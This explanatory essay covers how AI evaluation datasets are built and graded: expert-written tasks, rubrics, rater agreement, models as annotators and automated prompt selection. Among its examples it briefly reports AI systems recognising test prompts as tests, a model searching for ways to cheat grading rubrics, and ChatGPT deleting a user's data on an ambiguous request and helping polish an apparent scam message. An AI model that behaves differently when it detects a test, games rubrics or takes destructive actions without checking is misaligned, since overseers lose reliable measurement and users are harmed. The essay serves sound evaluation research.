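The GDPval figure is the value of the work in each task, not what OpenAI paid to have the task written and reviewed. Grading is another large expense. In the original experiment, each model attempted the 220 public tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so evaluating one model could take around 2,000 hours of expert time, or less if graders ranked several models' work together. OpenAI also trained a grader model, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader was less reliable on strong OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to favour answers in their own style.

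High costs keep expert-written datasets small. With 150 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, the margin of error is about eight points. Even that assumes the tasks are a random sample from some larger set, which expert-written tasks rarely are. A team with a fixed budget therefore has to decide whether to spend an extra 40 hours on one excellent coding task or on 16 to 20 POLLUX-style prompts. For the clinic, a sensible compromise would be to pay doctors to write the emergency cases and the rubrics, and to take the everyday questions from its message log once it has one.

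### When the expert uses a language model

A specialist who is supposed to spend two hours writing a prompt can now get a draft from a chatbot in seconds. There seems to be little public evidence from 2025 or 2026 on how often people hired to write evaluation datasets do this. Assuming it's rare would be unwise, because the temptation is strong and chatbot drafts may be hard to spot.

When an expert uses a language model to write a test case, the harm depends on what the expert was meant to contribute. Little is lost if a doctor uses a model to correct the grammar of a case. If the model invents the patient, the dataset tests other models on a model-generated case, without the clinical knowledge the team paid the doctor to provide. In GDPval, using a model would do the most harm in the finished work that professionals submit. Graders compare this work with a model's output, so if a professional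 secretly used a model, the graders would be comparing the output of two models.

The published safeguards mostly don't address whether a contributor used a chatbot to write the test case. Martynov and colleagues banned their writers from using text from the internet or consulting any printed or digital source, and supervisors checked that every prompt was original. This should catch copying, but a chatbot can also produce text that appears nowhere else. GDPval's interviews and background checks show that a contributor is qualified, and its reviews show that the task is good, but neither shows who wrote the task.

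FrontierCode's process probably makes it harder for experts to pass off a model's judgement as their own, although Cognition designed it to improve the scoring. A maintainer has to give a reason for each criterion and revise the task over several rounds with people who know the subject. Someone who had handed the judgement to a model would struggle in those discussions. Other teams could ask authors for their drafts and discuss a few cases with them, or look closely at anyone who finishes far faster than their colleagues. A clear rule about which parts of the work a model can do may be more useful than an outright ban. Lu and colleagues, for example, had Devin search for ways to cheat their rubrics. A model can keep searching without tiring, and the search doesn't change the maintainer's standards.

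### Does expert authorship make a dataset realistic?

Benchmark builders often present expert authorship as evidence of realism. GDPval's reviewers gave its tasks an average of 4.4 out of 5 for how well they represented the occupation, and a lawyer, a nurse and a retail executive all said the tasks resembled their work. This is good evidence that the tasks are plausible. But most of the reviewers came from the same pool as the task writers, and a set of plausible tasks can still differ from a normal working week. People who choose examples of their work probably prefer projects with a clear beginning and an impressive result to half-finished or confused ones.

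The best test would compare how well models perform on expert-written prompts and on real users' prompts for the same kind of task, but no such comparison seems to have been published. The nearest evidence is an experiment in GDPval, in which Patwardhan and colleagues rewrote the requests to leave out details such as where to find the data, how to approach the problem and what format to use. The new versions were 42% as long on average, and GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment shows that a model's results depend partly on how much an expert chooses to explain, but it can't show how much real requests would lower the score, because it used an earlier version of the public tasks and the researchers shortened the prompts on purpose.

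It is less clear whether GDPval's original requests explain too much. Graders said that 89% of them were about as clear and detailed as real instructions, and only 3% were overspecified. Yet Patwardhan and colleagues list precise instructions as a limitation, since in real life people often have to work out what the task is. Both could be right, because a manager's written request may well look like a GDPval prompt, but the employee who receives it also remembers earlier meetings and can ask questions. Some chatbot users write much shorter requests, such as "10 more".

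GPT-5.2 easily recognised traditional test prompts in OpenAI's deployment simulation study. This is also some reason to doubt that careful writing alone makes a prompt look like a user's, though the evidence is indirect because experts didn't write all of those prompts.

Some newer benchmarks try to reproduce the messiness of real work. FrontierCode's task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, an older coding benchmark, so that the model has to infer what the maintainer intends. *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work from Surge AI, which sells data to AI developers, includes incomplete instructions and conflicting records across 50 simulated jobs. In one, a client asks whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would qualify for a tax break, but didn't warn her that she would lose it if the sale was delayed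 past the end of August 2027.

This is better than asking Anna's question as an exam problem, and it requires a tax expert, because a client who doesn't know about the deadline can't complain that the assistant left it out. But an expert who deliberately leaves something out of a question already knows what is missing. Real users also make mistakes that no expert would think of, or ask for things that have no good answer. The clinic could make its test cases more realistic by giving its doctors a sample of real patient messages, used with permission and with personal details replaced by invented ones, and asking them to write the rubrics without otherwise changing the patients' wording.

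## Who decides what counts as a good answer?

A clinic that has collected real patients' messages still has to decide what counts as a good reply to each one. A doctor can write a reference answer, a group of doctors can agree on a rubric, or people can compare several replies and say which they prefer.

Whoever writes a reference answer decides what a reply should contain, but someone also has to decide how far a reply can depart from the reference. If the reference tells a patient to see a doctor within two days, it isn't obvious whether a reply that says "this week" should pass. Even when a question has only one correct answer, the recorded answer can be wrong.

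Rubrics break the judgement into parts, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026) sorts them by how finely they do so. A holistic rubric gives one overall verdict, an analytic rubric separately scores qualities such as clarity and depth, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions. Yes-or-no questions are easier to grade consistently, but they give more power to the people who choose and weight them, as doctors did for HealthBench. A bad reply can still meet every criterion if nobody thought to list what is wrong with it.

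People can choose between replies without criteria set in advance, so preference votes suit qualities that are easier to recognise than to describe. The team still has to choose who votes and which replies they compare. A vote also shows only which reply is better, so if both replies to a medical question are dangerous, the better one could still harm a patient.

### Can experts criticise answers instead of writing them?

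Having experts write answers is slow, so Microsoft researchers Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) had experts criticise models' answers and a model rewrite them. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, they call this method Subject Matter Expert Critique (SME-C). They tested it on 520 questions about publicly traded companies, such as how a firm's strategy had changed over ten years.

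Three unnamed chatbots with web access answered each question. The researchers then recruited 411 professionals with experience in finance, strategy or corporate analysis to compare the three answers side by side. The professionals chose the best answer for content, for format and overall, and wrote what they liked about their favourite and what would improve it. Most judged ten questions in 20 to 30 minutes, for $15. Together they wrote 3,853 critiques, or about seven per question.

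The professionals often disagreed. In a pilot with 101 of the questions, one answer won more than 60% of the votes on only 25. This is more agreement than chance would produce, since random voting by ten people per question would give about six such questions, but most questions still had no clear winner to use as a reference answer. The comments also differed, with 38% praising depth of information and 30% praising clarity and brevity.

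A language model turned the professionals' critiques into a rubric with five headings: depth, clarity and brevity, structure, summaries and comparison tables, and citations. None directly covers whether the figures are right. The model also added expectations that the professionals hadn't always expressed, such as comparing a company with its competitors. A team using this method should check which criteria came from the professionals and which from the model.

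Next, a model rewrote the answers in two ways. In critique-based refinement, it received a summary of the professionals' comments on that question. In vote-based refinement, it received only the answers and which one had won, and had to infer what made the winner better. Another 100 professionals then rated the winning original and its two rewrites from 1 to 10 without knowing which was which. They covered 50 questions and gave about ten sets of ratings for each.

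| Version | Average rating | Questions where it had the highest average | Share of people preferring it who wanted no further changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original winner | 6.87 | 18 | 42% |
| Critique-based rewrite | 7.33 | 22 | 52% |
| Vote-based rewrite | 7.29 | 10 | 41% |

Both rewrites scored significantly higher than the original, by a little under half a point, but did not differ significantly from each other. The test treated all 500 sets of ratings as independent although each person gave five, so it may overstate the certainty. The differences in the last column could also be due to chance. On a question about T-Mobile's profit margins, the critique-based rewrite raised the average from 5.7 to 8.3. The vote-based method was better at cutting irrelevant material, and shortened one answer from 1,643 words to 478.

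Rewriting helped weak answers most and made some strong ones worse. Answers that had originally scored 9 or 10 scored 2.2 points lower on average after rewriting. Part of this pattern is probably luck, because when ten people happen to give an original an unusually high average, its rewrites will tend to score lower even if all three versions are equally good.

The study gives good evidence that brief feedback from professionals can improve a model's answers, as judged by similar professionals. Collecting the feedback was also cheap and quick, at about $12 in pay and roughly 15 to 22 minutes of combined time per question, whereas Ling and colleagues estimate that an expert needs two to four hours to write one answer. The evidence for collecting written comments is weaker, since votes alone did almost as well.

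But the study can't show that critique is as good as expert writing, because the blind check included no answers written by experts. The 50 questions were also the ones on which the first group had agreed most, so the results may not carry over to questions that divide experts. Many participants were what Ling and colleagues call semi-experts, and seeing answers side by side may have encouraged them to reward headings and tables over content. Rewriting can also introduce invented facts. The researchers recommend SME-C for judging whether an answer is useful and well presented, but not for precise facts or figures without a separate check, so an answer about profit margins would need one.

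### Criteria that change during grading

The professionals in the SME-C study could react to existing answers, which may be easier than describing a good answer from scratch. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people often work out their criteria only while grading, and called this criteria drift.

*Who Validates the Validators?* describes a study in which nine practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging a model's outputs and builds automatic checks from them. Most of the participants evaluated a model that picked out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. As they marked its outputs good or bad, some added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first rejected any output that contained something other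 than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

Participants also found that they meant different things by the same rule. One said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." They all wanted no hashtags in the output, for example, but for "#Nike", one person wanted the model to leave Nike out altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign.

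Adding a criterion for an unforeseen mistake usually improves a rubric. Relaxing "all" to "most" is harder to judge, because the original rule may have been unrealistic or the participants may have lowered their standards to fit what the model could do. The study can't show which happened. It had only nine participants and a small task, so it shows that criteria drift occurs but not how common it is.

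In a later study, *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people who use grader models at work to refine a model's scores for tasks such as screening job applicants and prioritising patients. The participants also found their criteria gradually, and one wondered, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" Three of the researchers had worked on the 2024 study, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

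People can also apply stable criteria inconsistently. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The consistency of their overall ratings was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. A person's rating had to move by more than four points on a ten-point scale to show with confidence that their view had changed. Yet the researchers gave qualities such as originality and clarity much the same importance both times. An AI system tuned to the first set of ratings produced ideas that scored better in the second round, but the improvement disappeared after correcting for the shift in the researchers' ratings of the unchanged idea.

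A team can define the construct before testing and still allow for criteria drift. The clinic can decide at the start that it is testing whether the assistant recognises emergencies, and treat the detailed rubric as a draft. Its doctors would then read replies from several models, revise the rubric and regrade the early replies. Using several models makes the rubric less likely to be tailored to one model's output. The clinic should stop changing the rubric before it compares products.

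### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

To find out whether a rubric works, a team can have two people apply it independently and see how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead, because two people who accept nearly everything will agree often even if they barely read the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here, pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each person kept their overall acceptance rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

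Suppose two experts each judge the same 100 answers.

| | Expert B accepts | Expert B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A accepts | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Expert A rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, so pₒ is 0.80. Each accepts 80% of the answers. By chance, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is therefore

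κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

The table shows why this is much less impressive than 80%. Of the 30 answers that at least one expert rejected, the experts agreed on only 10, so they disagreed about most of the cases that matter if the dataset is meant to catch bad answers.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If the experts had both accepted 40 answers, both rejected another 40 and disagreed on the remaining 20, with each accepting 10 of those, their agreement would still be 80%, but kappa would be 0.6. The full table is therefore worth publishing along with kappa.

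Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends Fleiss' kappa when more than two raters all label every case, and Krippendorff's alpha when different raters label different cases. None of these measures shows why raters disagree.

### Why raters disagree

If a patient tells a clinic's AI assistant about a headache and a fever, and it replies that the patient should see a doctor soon, several doctors judging whether that reply is safe might disagree for very different reasons.

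One doctor may have labelled a case carelessly, missing the word "fever", and would probably correct the label on a second reading. Two others may disagree because the question is unclear. The instructions don't say whether "soon" is urgent enough, and the clinic can fix this by rewriting them. Another two may understand the question perfectly and still reasonably disagree. One would send many healthy people to hospital to avoid missing a case of meningitis, while the other thinks that does more harm than good, and neither has made a mistake.

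The clinic can investigate why its doctors disagree by giving them some of the same cases again, rewriting the instructions and having them relabel, and asking for their reasons. Inconsistent answers from the same doctor suggest carelessness, while much better agreement after the rewrite suggests that the question was unclear. If the doctors still disagree and can defend their answers, the disagreement is probably reasonable.

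Carelessness may explain less of the disagreement among annotators than teams assume. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports an analysis of two widely used preference datasets, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples. Pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

Clearer instructions are still worth having, and *Thomson* (2026) recommends screening draft guidelines against a checklist before experts spend time on them. But someone has to check that the new wording means what people intended. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a language model clarified rubrics without seeing any human labels. Grader models then agreed more with one another, but no more with people than before.

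Experts can disagree sharply about what counts as a good answer on mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages. Their inter-rater reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes could be fatal. In interviews, one psychiatrist said they put safety first, another focused on keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that neither better measurement nor more raters would remove such differences.

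That conclusion may be too strong. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who rated chatbots' handling of suicide risk with a different rubric reached a reliability of about 0.77. The two studies used different conversations and raters, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that some of the psychiatrists' disagreement depended on the rubric they used.

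A strict rubric can also produce agreement by settling a dispute in advance. If it gives full marks only for telling the person to call a crisis line, a psychiatrist who would first keep them talking has to mark that approach down. Kraus and Kroll recount how UCLA researchers worked so hard to get raters to agree about television violence that they put America's Funniest Home Videos in the same category as the crime show Walker, Texas Ranger, a grouping few viewers would have agreed with.

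### What to do with conflicting labels

Most scoring systems need one label per case, so a team has to decide what to do when its raters disagree, such as when three doctors call a reply safe and two call it dangerous.

| Method | Result | Works best when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Safe" | There is one right answer and mistakes are random | Hides a minority that may be right |
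| Adjudication | The doctors discuss the case, or another expert decides | The case is difficult but more thought could settle it | The most senior or confident person may win |
| Keeping all labels | 60% safe, 40% dangerous | Reasonable people disagree | Treats careless labels as real opinions |

Majority vote is quick, but it gives a reply that three of five doctors considered safe the same label as one that all five considered safe. Adjudication takes longer and can produce a reason as well as a label, and the reason may help the clinic improve its rubric. Keeping all the labels preserves the difference between the two replies, but the clinic must still decide whether a 60% safe vote is enough to release the assistant. For a safety test, it might fail any reply that even one doctor calls dangerous after rereading it.

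Averaging ratings can create a standard that nobody holds. If one psychiatrist gives a reply 1 out of 5 and another gives it 5, the average of 3 describes neither view.

Kraus and Kroll suggest choosing a method by how subjective the task is. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is just error. Deciding whether a sentence is sexist draws on people's beliefs and experiences, so a team should keep the range of answers after removing obvious mistakes. Many tasks fall between the two. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical method for checking whether the labels fit one shared truth or several valid readings.

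None of these methods corrects for asking the wrong people. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts compared the same pairs of answers from six models. In the 2,885 comparisons where the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups still chose different labels 23.6% of the time and opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Two people are a small sample of either group, so some of these differences would probably also appear between two pairs of experts.

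The choice of raters didn't change the ranking of the six models because the differences mostly cancelled out, but this was partly luck. When Jha repeatedly resampled the data, changing the raters changed at least one model's rank in 28% of the samples. For ten models spread evenly over the same range of scores, the estimated chance of such a change was 86%. The differences don't cancel out when a team uses individual labels, for instance to check a grader model. All three grader models that Jha tested agreed more with the crowd workers than with the experts, by about four to seven percentage points. A claim that a grader "agrees with humans" should therefore specify which kind of rater it was compared with.

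### Can models replace the raters?

A model can label thousands of cases for the price of a few hours of an expert's time. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models reproduce expert labels on 200 cases from each of five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine. Each model received the guidelines that the human experts had used.

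The results varied widely, even within one field. Among the four models without built-in reasoning, the best matched 86.5% of the expert labels on one legal dataset but only 47% on another. Their averages across all five datasets ranged from 64% to 69%. Telling these models to think step by step lowered every average slightly, and the two reasoning models were only slightly better. Letting three models discuss their answers helped more, although one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its answers even when the others were right. Tseng and colleagues didn't have new experts label the same cases, so it's unclear how much better a person would have done.

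*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) covers a broader range of tasks, comparing 11 models with human judgements on 20 datasets. On datasets with categorical labels, the best models' average kappa was only 0.28. GPT-4o reached 0.84 on a set of ordinary instruction-following tasks but −0.24 on one about the safety of conversations, where individual people also agreed poorly with the combined human label (0.27). On datasets with graded scores, all the models matched non-experts better than experts, which fits Jha's later finding. The models also judged text written by people more reliably than text written by models, which is a problem for using them to grade model output.

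The models in both studies are now old, but newer ones don't always make good substitutes for human labellers either. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that takes several human labels for each case, replaces one with the model's label, and measures whether agreement within the group falls. By default, a model passes if the test shows that disagreement rises by less than 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). With the best of five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 47%, though trying five methods also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task.

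This test suits the decision teams face because it compares a model with a typical human rater rather than a perfect one. It usually needs only about 100 cases with several human labels each, which even a small team can afford. But a model can pass even if its labels don't reflect the views of a minority of raters, or if they repeat the majority's mistakes.

Models do best on the cases that people find easy to label. In *ReviewMap* (2026), five people with machine learning expertise labelled 470 comments from peer reviews. A panel of three leading models matched the human label on 97.2% of the comments where all five people agreed, but on only 74.6% of the rest. Disagreement between models can also show which cases people will find hard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where models mostly agreed,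 and 60% of the time where models disagreed.

The clinic could therefore have several models label its easier replies and send any they disagree on to doctors, but it shouldn't assume that the models are right whenever they agree. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), an astronomy study, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, three times the figure for the two human raters. Yet each model agreed with the professional rater's labels only slightly more than the other human did. Models can agree because they share a blind spot, so doctors should also read a random sample of the replies on which the models agree.

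## How well can software pick test cases from large collections?

A public log of chatbot prompts can hold hundreds of thousands of entries, while a test set may need only 500. Reading 200,000 prompts at 30 seconds each would take one person about ten months of full-time work, and many of the prompts would make poor test cases because they are greetings or questions that every model can answer. Several research teams have therefore used software to choose the prompts. The software is good at finding prompts that show which of two models is better, but the prompts it finds tend to look less like ordinary use.

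### From 200,000 prompts to 500

Most of these methods work in roughly the same way. Software converts each prompt into a list of numbers, called a vector, and groups prompts with similar vectors into topics, as Anthropic's Clio does with summaries of conversations. A language model scores each prompt against criteria the team wrote. The software then drops the low-scoring prompts and draws a few from each remaining topic, so that no single topic fills the set. If the online shop instead took its 500 highest-scoring messages, nearly all might be long arguments about refunds.

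Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, describe a system of this kind called BenchBuilder. They applied it to 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The software removed duplicates, conversations with more than one turn and anything not in English, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had:

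- **Specificity:** it asks for a well-defined output.
- **Domain knowledge:** it tests knowledge of a particular field.
- **Complexity:** it has several parts or levels.
- **Problem-solving:** it requires working something out, not just reciting facts.
- **Creativity:** it needs a creative approach.
- **Technical accuracy:** the answer has to be precise and correct.
- **Real-world application:** it relates to a practical use.

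BenchBuilder produced Arena-Hard-Auto, a 500-prompt benchmark, by filtering prompts and topics by score. "Yo, what up my brother" scored zero, a question about who was US president in 1975 scored four, a physics problem about an accelerating aeroplane scored six, and a request for a program that counts the faces in a video scored seven. BenchBuilder discarded every prompt that scored below six and every topic that averaged below five. It then picked 250 of the more than 500 remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each.

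When GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, only about 18% reached the cut-off of six. A prompt can lack at most one of the seven qualities and still pass, so a request for a birthday poem, which needs neither technical accuracy nor much problem-solving, is very unlikely to qualify. The researchers chose the qualities and the cut-off, and the software applied those choices 200,000 times.

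Li and colleagues checked GPT-4 Turbo's labels on 200 prompts and found 85.6% agreement with the majority vote of three other models. No person labelled prompts for this check, so it can't reveal a mistake that all four models share, such as treating a long prompt as a complex one.

Selecting the prompts for Arena-Hard-Auto cost about $500, or $45 with a cheaper model. Li and colleagues estimate that GPQA, a set of about 500 expert-written science questions, cost over $120,000. But that cost included an answer key, which Arena-Hard-Auto doesn't have.

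### What the scores measured

Arena-Hard-Auto tests a model by having a grader model compare the tested model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, an early version of GPT-4. The grader writes its own answer to each prompt before judging, and it judges each pair of answers twice, with their order swapped the second time. The 1,000 judgements cost about $20 per tested model.

Li and colleagues wanted Arena-Hard-Auto to distinguish between models and to rank them as people would. They measured separability as the percentage of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Of the 190 pairs among 20 models, Arena-Hard-Auto separated 166 (87.4%). MT-Bench, an older set of 80 handwritten tasks, separated 43 (22.6%).

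For agreement with human preferences, they compared each pair's order with the order from Chatbot Arena's votes:

- +1 if both sources separate the two models and put them in the same order
- −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders
- 0 if either source can't separate them

The average was 90.9% for Arena-Hard-Auto and 26.6% for MT-Bench. Li and colleagues define this as an average over all pairs, but then it couldn't exceed 85.8%, because the human votes separated only that share of the pairs and every other pair would score zero. They probably left out the pairs that the votes couldn't separate.

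The paper's best-known figure, a 98.6% correlation with human rankings, comes from a comparison with Chatbot Arena votes on hard English prompts only, after statistical adjustments for answer length and formatting. The correlation with votes on all English prompts, without the adjustments, was 93.2%.

The 20 models included GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, so the results don't measure how well the same prompts would separate the models of late 2026. In the original paper, the best models already had a win rate of about 79% against the baseline.

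Adjusting for style improved the benchmark. Without the adjustment, Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 44.5 to 53.5 when the researchers told it to answer in as much detail as possible. With the adjustment, the same instruction lowered its score slightly, from 41.7 to 39.8. The researchers also found that combining two grader models matched human rankings better than using GPT-4 Turbo alone. In April 2025 the project released Arena-Hard v2.0, which has 500 new prompts, newer graders and a separate set of 250 creative writing prompts, a kind of request that the original criteria mostly excluded.

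### WildBench and MixEval

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built the *WildBench* benchmark from WildChat conversations. They removed very short and very long requests, toxic content and near-duplicates, and kept only the last conversation from each device. Three models rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks, and the researchers dropped any that all three rated easy. They then drew 1,500 tasks, keeping the mix of categories close to the original, and human reviewers cut these to 1,024.

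*MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024) used software to match real web queries to the most similar questions in a pool of existing benchmarks, and used those questions as test cases. A web query about a historical battle, for example, might lead to a trivia question about the same war. Scoring is cheap because the benchmark questions already have recorded answers. The team can also draw a new version of the set in under a minute. The drawback is that a model answers a question on a similar topic, not the query somebody wrote.

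| Benchmark | What the software selects | What people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Prompts with at least six of seven qualities, spread across topics | Not the quality labels, which other models checked |
| WildBench | Tasks that at least one of three models didn't consider easy, in realistic proportions | Every final task, and the checklist for grading each one |
| MixEval | Existing benchmark questions that resemble web queries | Hand-picked examples for testing the software that detects queries |

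WildBench has the most human checking. GPT-4 Turbo summarised what each user wanted to help reviewers decide whether the task made sense. Models also drafted checklists of five to ten questions, and people verified that these were clear and relevant.

### Better at ranking, less like ordinary use

Selecting hard prompts can skew a dataset towards technical tasks. Lin and colleagues found that coding and debugging make up over 57% of Arena-Hard, whereas Chatterji and colleagues found that technical help accounted for only about 5% of ChatGPT messages by July 2025. Ni and colleagues also found a strong technical bias in Arena-Hard, which they attribute to how it samples hard prompts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven qualities may favour technical fields.

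Selection also changes what a score means. Suppose the shop tests two assistants on 1,000 ordinary messages. Both handle 900 well and both fail on 20. Only assistant A succeeds on another 50, and only assistant B succeeds on the remaining 30, so A scores 95% and B scores 93%. If the shop keeps only the 80 messages on which they differ, A scores 62.5% and B scores 37.5%. A's failure rate on those messages overstates how often it fails customers, because the selection removed the 900 messages that both assistants handled well.

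But the smaller set is a good way to find out which assistant did better. The 920 messages that produced the same result for both don't help with that comparison, and grading them costs money. A developer who has to choose between two versions of a model every week needs a test that can tell them apart, and doesn't need to know the failure rate each time. A representative set can be a poor choice for this kind of ranking.

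Selection can reverse a ranking when it favours one kind of request. Suppose A's 50 extra successes are mostly short questions about deliveries, while B's 30 are mostly complicated refund disputes. A filter for complexity might keep 10 of A's and 25 of B's. B would then rank higher, although A serves more customers well. That ranking would be correct for complicated requests, but the shop would be wrong to apply it to all requests.

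A team can limit this problem by selecting for difficulty within each topic. WildBench keeps roughly the original mix of categories. MixEval-Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult questions. The software that picks them favours questions that many models got wrong, but rejects draws that would move the set too far from the original spread of topics. Even then, the hard cases within a topic may not be typical of it. WildBench's requests average 979 characters, more than twice the length of Arena-Hard's, and a customer who writes that much probably differs from one who writes a single line.

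### Does agreement with human rankings make prompts representative?

A benchmark can correlate highly with Chatbot Arena even if its prompts don't reflect real use, although benchmark builders often cite such a correlation as evidence that they do. An experiment that Li and colleagues ran for another purpose illustrates this. They compared Arena-Hard-Auto with two sets of 500 prompts drawn at random from Chatbot Arena. The random sets were more representative of what the site's users ask, but their correlations with human rankings were only 0.65 and 0.73, against 0.95 for the selected prompts. The gap was even larger for WildChat, where the correlation was 0.46 for 250 random prompts and 0.92 for 250 selected ones.

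Chance explains some of the disagreement between the grader and people, since Chatbot Arena's ranking averages over a million votes and can stay reliable even with many trivial prompts. Chance can't explain all of it, because the random sets still separated about three-quarters of the model pairs with confidence. The grader was often consistent and still disagreed with people. One possible reason is that when two answers to an easy prompt are both correct, the verdict depends on style, and the grader and the voters may prefer different styles.

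The grader matters on hard prompts too. When Li and colleagues kept the same 500 prompts but replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the grader, the correlation with human rankings fell from 93% to 77%.

Existing benchmarks also suggest that a narrow test can rank models well. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, and its topics overlap heavily with those of ordinary web queries. Yet according to Ni and colleagues, its rankings had a correlation of only 0.37 with Chatbot Arena's. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, covers a tiny part of what people ask, but its correlation was 0.78. This is probably because models that do well at one kind of task tend to do well at others, as the results of Desai and colleagues also suggest.

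Breadth seems to help. Ten of the 13 general benchmarks that Ni and colleagues examined had a correlation above 0.5 with the human ranking, compared with one of the eight specialised ones. But very different mixtures can also produce nearly the same ranking. Across 14 models, Arena-Hard's scores had a correlation of 0.93 with votes on Chatbot Arena's hard prompts, and the main measure of WildBench, which contains far less code, reached 0.97. The two benchmarks can't both match the mix of requests from Chatbot Arena's users. Those users aren't typical either, since Ni and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena prompts were more technical than queries from the wider web.

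A high correlation with human votes is good evidence that a benchmark can stand in for them when ranking similar models. To find out whether the benchmark's prompts are representative, a team has to compare them with a sample of prompts from real use.

### Directing people to the right conversations

Software can also set the order in which people read candidates and leave the final choice to them. This suits safety work, where interesting conversations are rare and a random sample would waste most of a reviewer's time.

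OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) method combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find valuable data for safety evaluations. A logistic classifier is a simple formula that turns a vector into a probability, such as the chance that a conversation concerns self-harm, and it takes almost no compute compared with a reasoning model. The name suggests a repeating process in which the reasoning model labels a small sample, the classifier learns from those labels and searches the remaining data, and the reasoning model then examines what the classifier finds.

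In another OpenAI method, described in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), reasoning models looked for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then judged whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain it. Software grouped the results into common themes. Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

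Some of the problems would have been hard to anticipate. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but did not make clear whether to remove only some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted the rows, and the user lost all their data. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight consecutive replies by asking whether the user wanted it to continue, which would look harmless in a test of a single reply, and the user eventually told it to stop.

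Doubling the rate of violations is a useful but modest gain. Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates, but if 2% of other conversations contained a violation, about 4% of those with a worsening mood would, and a reviewer would still find no violation in 24 out of 25. The second step, in which a model diagnoses the cause, is therefore very important. OpenAI tested this step by comparing models' severity ratings with human experts' labels on a set with more bad behaviour than normal traffic. GPT-5 matched the experts better than the older o3 and o1.

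The search also depends on users noticing a problem or at least becoming unhappy, so it may miss flattering but false answers that leave people in a better mood. One of Sheahan's examples was found by luck. ChatGPT had polished a message asking someone for a gift card, probably as part of a romance scam. The software flagged the conversation because the pleas for money sounded like the user's own distress, and it might not have flagged a calmer message.

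*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google looks for cases that confuse a model among advertisements that may break its rules, such as clickbait. A language model first labels a large collection of ads as clickbait or harmless. Software then clusters each group separately and looks for places where the clusters overlap. It picks pairs of ads from these overlaps that are very similar but have different labels, and sends them to experts. If the experts have time for only some of the pairs, the software prioritizes those that cover more of the collection.

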